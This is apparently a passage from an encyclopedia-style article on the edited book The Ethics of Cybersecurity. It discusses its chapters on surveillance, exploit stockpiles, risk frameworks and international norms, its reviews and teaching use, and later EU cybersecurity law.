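Monitoring can also distribute harm unfairly even when the software works as intended. Suppose, for illustration, that a system screens ten million people, of whom 100 are planning attacks on the power grid. If it catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it produces about 10,000 false suspects, and fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags is dangerous. If the rate of false flags is twice as high for one ethnic group, its innocent members are twice as likely to be wrongly suspected. Applying van de Poel's test therefore requires error rates for each group as well as a count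 of the attacks prevented.

### Secret stockpiles of software flaws

A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw unknown to its maker, who has had zero days to fix it. Viganò and colleagues name the United States, Brazil, Britain, India and Israel as prominent government buyers of these exploits. The purchases are secret, so the chapter relies on what hackers have disclosed to describe how the market works, and it documents no particular sale.

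Each government that buys exploits hopes to protect itself by threatening others, but if all do so, all become less secure. Van de Poel also considers it unfair that citizens and companies bear the risk of flaws that agencies hide from them, usually without any democratic decision. Dunn Cavelty concludes that cybersecurity policy should be "decidedly anti-vulnerability" and give strong weight to privacy.

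The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack supports that position. George Lucas, a retired ethics professor at the US Naval Academy, writes in his chapter that North Korea took the program from the dark web after someone stole it from the US National Security Agency, and used it against banks and hospitals. In fact, the stolen part was the exploit that let the ransomware spread between computers. The agency had built that exploit on a software flaw it kept secret. Disclosing the flaw would not have protected everyone, because many victims had not installed a patch that Microsoft released two months before the attack.

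Viganò and colleagues accept that an exploit is not harmful in itself and that its use can be moral or immoral, which leaves room for some secrecy. Keeping quiet about flaws in a program that only a hostile army uses puts few citizens at risk. Secrecy is more dangerous when the flaw is in an operating system that runs a country's own hospitals, and the longer an agency keeps the flaw secret, the more time others have to find or steal it.

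### Principles, rights and probable harm

Loi and Christen (2020), in *Ethical Frameworks for Cybersecurity*, describe several ways to judge such measures. One comes from the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 to guide research on computers and networks. The report adapts principlism, and Loi and Christen list three of its principles: respect for persons, beneficence (which here includes reducing harm) and justice. They omit the fourth, respect for law and public interest, which is particularly relevant when the state does the monitoring.

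In one case, investigators track a network of hijacked computers whose victims include foreign embassies and the Tibetan government-in-exile. They first monitor suspected victims' networks without consent, then ask the owners for consent before collecting more data, and later notify the people affected. Under the principles, consent and notification show respect for persons, and storing the data securely serves beneficence.

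An agency that protects a power grid can ask the electricity company for consent to monitor its network, but it cannot ask everyone whose messages cross that network. Where getting consent is not feasible, the justification for monitoring is beneficence, and the probable benefits must clearly exceed the probable harm. Justice also requires that one group not bear the burden of monitoring for the benefit of another.

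The rights-based approach, which is influential in EU law, assesses whether a measure violates a human right. Loi and Christen follow the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who distinguishes two meanings of "balance": trading part of a right for security, and checks and balances, where every stronger security measure comes with stronger safeguards. Hildebrandt's triple test, based on the European Convention on Human Rights, allows an infringement only if it is lawful, has a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Judges interpret the last condition as requiring proportionality.

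Exodus, the Italian police spyware, had a legitimate aim but probably fails the rights-based test, because the law on such spyware was vague and the police did not need to infect the phones of people they did not suspect. Monitoring the power grid is harder to judge, because its necessity depends on how likely an attack is and whether a less intrusive measure would stop it. Loi and Christen conclude that the rights-based approach, like principlism, cannot avoid estimating probabilities.

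They show what this involves by putting numbers on an emergency response team's dilemma over ransomware. Criminals have infected 1,000 hospital computers. If the team isolates the computers and shuts down the payment servers, the ransomware will corrupt or delete the data, with a 1 in 1,000 chance per computer that a patient dies. If the team waits a month, a partner company has a 65% chance of producing a decryption tool. If the company fails, the infection will spread to a million more computers and cost society €400 million.

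The chance that at least one patient dies after a shutdown is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Loi and Christen put the expected cost of waiting at €260 million, but they multiply the €400 million loss by the chance of success. The correct figure uses the 35% chance of failure, which gives €140 million. They then compare several theories of risk.

| Theory | What the team would consider | Main difficulty |
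|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | all harms, weighted by their probability | many small losses can outweigh a death |
| Maximin | the worst outcome of each option, however unlikely | a tiny chance of disaster can rule out a useful measure |
| Absolute rights | whether an option carries any risk of violating a right | almost every action carries some risk |
| Rights with a threshold | whether that risk exceeds a limit, such as 5% | nobody can easily justify a particular limit |
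| Contractualism | the strongest complaint that any single person could make | it is disputed whether to discount a complaint for low probability |

The threshold theory has a further problem, which Loi and Christen do not discuss. It is unclear whether the limit applies to the risk that anyone is harmed or to each person's own risk. They say a 5% limit would forbid the shutdown because the risk that somebody dies is over 60%. But if each computer holds a different patient's data, each patient's own risk is only 0.1%, and the same limit applied to each patient would allow the shutdown. Mass monitoring raises the same question. In the power grid example, each innocent person has a 0.1% risk of wrongful suspicion, yet the agency can be practically certain that it will suspect thousands of innocent people.

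### Expectations and data protection

Loi and Christen's own framework extends Nissenbaum's contextual integrity from flows of information to all the dealings between people that a security measure changes. It has six steps. Suppose a grid operator wants to let a security agency inspect the data from household electricity meters:

1. Identify the context, here the supply of electricity to homes.
2. Identify the information and relationships affected. Meter readings can reveal when people are at home.
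3. Identify the norms that would change. Data that customers supplied for billing would reach investigators.
4. Treat such a change as a red flag, which counts against the measure unless the remaining steps justify it.
5. Identify the social goals and the EU values and rights at stake, such as a reliable power supply, privacy and non-discrimination.
6. Ask whether the measure serves those goals and whether it conflicts with those rights.

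The method would probably lead to inspecting the commands that control grid equipment and leaving household readings alone. It is good at exposing changes that a purely technical review would miss. But it starts from what people expect, and people who have long lived under surveillance may expect very little privacy. Its last step also requires the same risk estimates as the other frameworks.

Eva Schlehahn, a legal researcher at the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein, argues that data protection and cybersecurity have much in common, and that state surveillance tools can harm both. In 2011 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, discovered a government spy program that allowed remote control of a device and weakened its security. Proposals to give police access to encrypted messages carry a similar risk. The EU's cybersecurity agency warned in 2016 that weakening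 encryption could also undermine digital signatures.

Schlehahn wants organisations to assess risks from the standpoint of the people whose data they hold, whereas a company's security department usually considers the company's finances and reputation. She recommends a German model that adds three goals to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Unlinkability limits how far anyone can collect and combine data, transparency lets people see what happens to their data, and intervenability lets them object or correct the data. She also doubts that one agency can both secure communications and exploit their flaws without the two missions conflicting.

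Her proposals suit police forces and infrastructure operators better than intelligence services. EU data protection law does not govern those services' own national security work, so the assessments she describes largely do not cover the most secretive surveillance. For that surveillance, she relies on broader demands that it be necessary and proportionate.

### From a state of nature to norms

There is no government above states to enforce such demands between them. Lucas compares cyberspace to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, a war of all against all. Hobbes named "diffidence", meaning mistrust, as one cause of this war, and Lucas adds each party's belief in its own superior wisdom. He accuses cybersecurity experts of the same fault, pointing out that at least five people or companies claimed to have discovered Stuxnet first.

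Hobbes's remedy was a powerful sovereign, but many users of cyberspace reject one. Lucas hopes that norms will emerge from experience and self-interest instead. States have mostly turned to theft, disinformation and election interference, which he calls "state-sponsored hacktivism", rather than the destructive attacks on dams and power grids that experts had predicted. He sees this as a sign of restraint, though he also says these methods are cheaper and harder to trace.

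Lucas differs most on this point from Viganò and colleagues, who see an arms race in the same events. The Calpine intrusion cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody knows whether the hackers would have caused a blackout if they had stayed undetected. Lucas's evidence for restraint is also compatible with serious harm, since election interference attacks the democratic rights that van de Poel counts under fairness, even though it destroys no machinery.

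Lucas also recognises the difficulty posed by David Hume's argument that what people do cannot by itself establish what they ought to do. He replies that a community with a shared practice can gradually develop a common purpose, an idea he takes from Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre rejected this use of his work, and it is doubtful whether rival states share enough of a purpose for the idea to apply.

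Reto Inversini, a malware analyst for the Swiss government, and Paul Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador, put more emphasis on deliberate cooperation. According to Viganò and colleagues, Inversini's chapter on cyber peace proposes that states adopt common norms of collaboration and share information to build trust. Stockpiling security flaws hinders this, since a government is unlikely to share flaws it plans to exploit. Meyer traces the diplomatic effort to put norms in writing and cites a 2018 American intelligence estimate that more than 30 states could carry out cyberattacks.

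The phrase "responsible state behaviour" comes from a 2015 report by a UN group of governmental experts, according to Global Partners Digital (2020). Under the report's voluntary norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure and should encourage people to report software flaws. When *The Ethics of Cybersecurity* appeared, a new expert group and a working group open to all UN members were examining the same subject. Both produced agreed reports in 2021. A second working group ended in July 2025 with an agreement to create a permanent forum for negotiation, the Global Mechanism, and to hold its first organisational meeting by March 2026. The 2015 norms are still voluntary.

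Scholars disagree about how much these norms achieve. Henschke (2022), in *Cybersecurity, Critical Infrastructure, and Ethics*, holds that cyberspace does have international norms. *Cyber Ethics*, an essay on hybrid warfare, expresses some sympathy for critics who are tired of grand regulatory schemes and "lofty hopes for eventual cyber peace". *Cyberwarfare norms and the attribution imperative* says the development of norms has stagnated and proposes that states repeatedly and publicly name those responsible for attacks. Its example is the war in Ukraine.

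Public accusations could partly answer Hume's objection, because a state that condemns an attack treats it as wrong, not merely unusual. The accusations would be more convincing if the governments making them did not buy exploits for similar attacks.

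## Reviews and use in teaching

Mary Manjikian, a professor at Regent University in Virginia, reviewed the book for the journal *Prometheus* in December 2020. She called it "a valuable overview of the issues and dilemmas" in the ethics of cybersecurity, particularly in the European context. She recommended it to graduate students and academic researchers, and thought some of the essays would also be useful to undergraduates. Springer quotes these remarks, and no other review, on its page for the book. Since publishers select praise, the quotation is good evidence of which readers she thought the book would suit, but it may leave out any criticisms she made.

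Manjikian also had some connection to the book and its editors. Her textbook *Cybersecurity Ethics* had covered the same subject in 2017, and the editors name it in their introduction as a rare example of broad coverage. Christen later endorsed its second edition as "a rich and valuable resource for students". This doesn't make the review insincere. Few people had written broadly on the subject, so any journal looking for a qualified reviewer would soon have thought of her. But her praise is weaker evidence than the same words from a reviewer the editors had not just complimented in print.

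*Outlining Future Challenges of Cybersecurity* (Christen, 2019), a set of slides for a workshop in Zurich, quotes two anonymous referees of the manuscript. One was "very excited to see this in print", and the other praised the structure, the topics and the quality of each article. Christen was presenting the project's results and had no reason to include complaints. The first referee's remark that the book assumes "a degree of understanding on the part of the reader" is more useful, because it agrees with Manjikian's view that the book suits graduate students best.

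The chapters differ in how much background they require. Herrmann and Pridöhl use short pieces of program code to explain two common weaknesses, buffer overflows (in which a program writes more data into a part of its memory than fits there) and SQL injections (in which an attacker enters database commands into something like a login form). A philosophy student may find that difficult. A computer science student will probably struggle more with Loi and Christen's comparison of theories of risk. Weber and Kleine's chapter on pacemakers and health cards requires little background in either field, so it is a good place for undergraduates to start.

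The European focus matters most in the legal chapters. Students in Texas can use van de Poel's value clusters unchanged, but they will learn little about the law they will work under from a chapter on EU regulation. Manjikian's textbook may suit them better. It features the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics prominently, and several of the textbook's endorsers worked at American military institutions such as the Army War College.

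### The CANVAS teaching materials

The CANVAS consortium used the book and three other products to reach people outside research. CORDIS's *Constructing an Alliance for Value-driven Cybersecurity* lists the other three as briefing packages for policymakers, a reference curriculum for university teachers and industry trainers, and a free online course for students. The book forms part of the curriculum.

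Four briefing packages, in English, French and German, each contain a four-page policy brief and a set of slides. They cover trust, data protection, fundamental rights and the consistency of EU policy.

According to Cyberwatching.eu's *CANVAS Reference Curriculum*, every lecture in the curriculum comes with a summary, learning goals, slides, reading and videos. The consortium also wrote nine case studies, each with a one-page description and a two-page example solution. Christen shows how these materials fit together in a lecture on EU law. Students read three chapters of the book, including Schlehahn's on the state and one by Josep Domingo-Ferrer and Alberto Blanco-Justicia on technologies that protect privacy. They then discuss whether a systems administrator who comes across confidential information that points to a crime should tell the police.

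This is a good exercise because the administrator has a duty to both the employer and the possible victims. The example solutions should help engineers who have never taught ethics. But they could do some harm if a teacher uses them as an answer key and marks only whether students call the police, because the students' reasons matter more.

F-Secure's *CANVAS delivers cyber security’s ethical path forward* reports that the online course, meant for the widest audience, opened in summer 2019 and required no special knowledge. Alexey Kirichenko, who works for F-Secure and co-wrote the book's chapter for security firms, thought the course could inform more people than any of the project's other results. The consortium's plan, reproduced in Opendata, web and dolomites' *CANVAS project deliverables*, was for a course of six to eight weeks, with about 40 hours of study, on Coursera or edX, two large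 teaching platforms. The course was to remain available as an archive after the project.

Christen eventually directed students to the project's own site. Someone has to maintain such a site after its funding ends, and the CANVAS grant ended in October 2019. The University of Zurich's *CANVAS Cybersecurity and Ethics* page still links to the project's main website, but the course may no longer work. The book is more likely to remain available because Springer and the university's archive both hold copies.

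### Two short courses on Treehouse

Treehouse, an online school that mainly teaches programming, offers two beginners' courses for college credit that closely follow chapters of the book. *Core Values and Value Conflicts in Cybersecurity* uses the main title of van de Poel's chapter and nearly the same headings. The other course follows Weber and Kleine's chapter on health care.

Springer published the book under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone adapt the text, even for profit, if they credit the authors, link to the licence and indicate any changes. Treehouse does not mention the book or its authors in either course description, so someone choosing a course cannot tell from the description whose arguments it teaches. Treehouse may still comply with the licence, because it can give credit in any reasonable form, including a notice inside the lessons.

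The course on values keeps much of the structure of van de Poel's chapter, including his four clusters of values, and gives a step to each of five conflicts, including privacy versus security, and security versus fairness and democracy. But the chapter is about 27 pages long, while the course has 19 steps and a stated length of 40 minutes, or about two minutes per step.

Treehouse's description loses some of the precision of van de Poel's clusters, which it sums up as a need to balance protection from cyber threats, individual rights, equitable treatment and transparency. "Individual rights" evidently stands for privacy, but van de Poel puts civil liberties under fairness. A student who learns only this summary may not notice that a surveillance programme can damage democratic rights even when it leaks nobody's secrets.

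The section on conflicts ends with a five-question quiz, which can check whether students remember the clusters but is a poor test of whether they can weigh them. The health course would be even harder to test with a quiz. Weber and Kleine connected usability with different principles in different papers, so a question asking which principles usability serves would have at least two defensible answers. A short essay on the German health card would show much better whether a student had understood the chapter.

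### Evidence of readership

The University of Zurich's archive recorded 351 downloads of The Ethics of Cybersecurity between 23 December 2020 and 14 November 2025, or about six a month. This count is partial because Springer also offers the book for free on its own site, and CANVAS offered it on another. The archive recorded only 91 views of the book's page, so either most people went straight to the file, perhaps from a search engine, or the two counters work differently. Neither figure shows how many people read the book or used it in teaching.

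CORDIS gives the project's own figures for its events, which were about 150 speakers and an audience of 670 at ten workshops and a final conference, and more than 800 listeners at one talk in the project's last month. After the project ended, CORDIS reported that several partners would soon use the materials in teaching and that several academic institutions had responded encouragingly. The partners' use was still only planned, and most of them were universities that had helped to make the materials. The Treehouse courses are better evidence that the book has reached classrooms beyond the project, because Treehouse was not a partner and had no obligation to use it.

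### What a course now has to add

The law has changed most visibly since the book was published. In Chapter 5, Gloria González Fuster and Lina Jasmontaite of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel trace how the EU brought together separate rules on telecommunications, critical infrastructure and cybercrime under the name of cybersecurity. They find that lawmakers considered fundamental rights only to a limited extent. This history is still useful, but students also need to learn about two later laws.

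The NIS2 Directive of 2022 replaced the EU's first general cybersecurity directive and covers more sectors. It makes senior managers responsible for approving and overseeing security measures. Organisations it covers must give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A class that discusses Morgan and Gordijn's advice on ransoms should consider these deadlines, because a company may have to alert the authorities before it has finished negotiating.

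In one of the book's introductory cases, a well-meaning hacker finds a dangerous flaw in an internet-connected device and tells the manufacturer, which does nothing, so the hacker considers going public. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from software to household devices, and from December 2027 it will require manufacturers to fix flaws without delay. The company's inaction could then be unlawful as well as irresponsible. This would reduce the hacker's problem but not remove it, because people would go on using the device while regulators investigated.

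The act also requires manufacturers, from September 2026, to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. They have 24 hours to send a first warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. This should speed up the defence, but it also gives public authorities early knowledge of flaws that may have no patch. Schlehahn's doubt that one agency can both secure communications and exploit their weaknesses applies here. Students could ask what should stop a response team from passing a report to an intelligence service. Pacemakers and other medical devices fall outside the act because the EU regulates them separately, so it does not settle the conflicts over implants that Weber and Kleine describe.

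The book's largest technical gap, which the editors acknowledged, is in its coverage of AI and cryptocurrencies. Christen and colleagues thought that "a new book" might concentrate on machine learning and systems that make decisions on their own. They expected defenders to use AI to supervise large networks, but feared that attackers would use it to find instabilities in electronic stock markets and send false buy or sell signals, or would corrupt the data that self-driving cars depend on. The book does discuss faked videos, automated propaganda accounts and some AI threats to infrastructure. Its treatment of ransomware would benefit from an added lesson on cryptocurrencies, since criminals usually demand payment in them and investigators can sometimes trace the payments.

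AI has also made the rules for disclosing flaws harder to apply. Morgan and Gordijn's grey hat reports one flaw and agrees on one deadline, but by 2026 AI tools could find flaws faster than many maintainers could repair them. Suppose a researcher uses AI to find 500 flaws in a program whose volunteers can repair ten a week. If the researcher publishes everything after 90 days, a common deadline, the volunteers will have fixed about 130 flaws, and criminals will learn of the other 370. Waiting a year would give the volunteers time to finish, but criminals with similar tools might find the same flaws first. Instead of setting a single deadline, the researcher could report the most dangerous flaws first, set a separate date for each group and supply tested repairs with the reports. Teachers should also ask students whether fairness, as well as security, requires someone who can produce 500 reports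 in a few days to help the volunteers with the work.

Miller and Bossomaier (2024), in *Cybersecurity, Ethics, and Collective Responsibility*, fill part of the gap. Seumas Miller, a philosopher, wrote the 2020 collection's chapter on propaganda when he was already working on this book with Terry Bossomaier, a computer scientist. Both books cover business, health and conflict between states, but Miller and Bossomaier also discuss autonomous weapons and predictive policing, in which the police use data to forecast crime. They argue throughout from a liberal democratic standpoint, whereas the collection's 25 contributors do not share a single theory. The later book is therefore better for a student who wants one connected argument, and the collection is better for comparing approaches.

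Both books are free to read, but Oxford University Press published the later one under a stricter licence, which forbids commercial use and sharing adapted versions. A lecturer may hand out the text unchanged, but Treehouse would need permission to turn a chapter into a course.

Its most useful addition for a class may be the idea of "webs of prevention". Miller and Bossomaier use the phrase for responsibilities that people share through their roles in institutions and that together protect against attacks. They think these webs need new regulation and redesigned roles as well as technical measures such as encryption and patches. The idea suits the problem of ransom payments, which no single victim can solve. Students will have more to discuss if they are asked what insurers, police forces and software makers owe to the next victim, and to the firm that refuses to pay, than if they consider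 only one company's decision.
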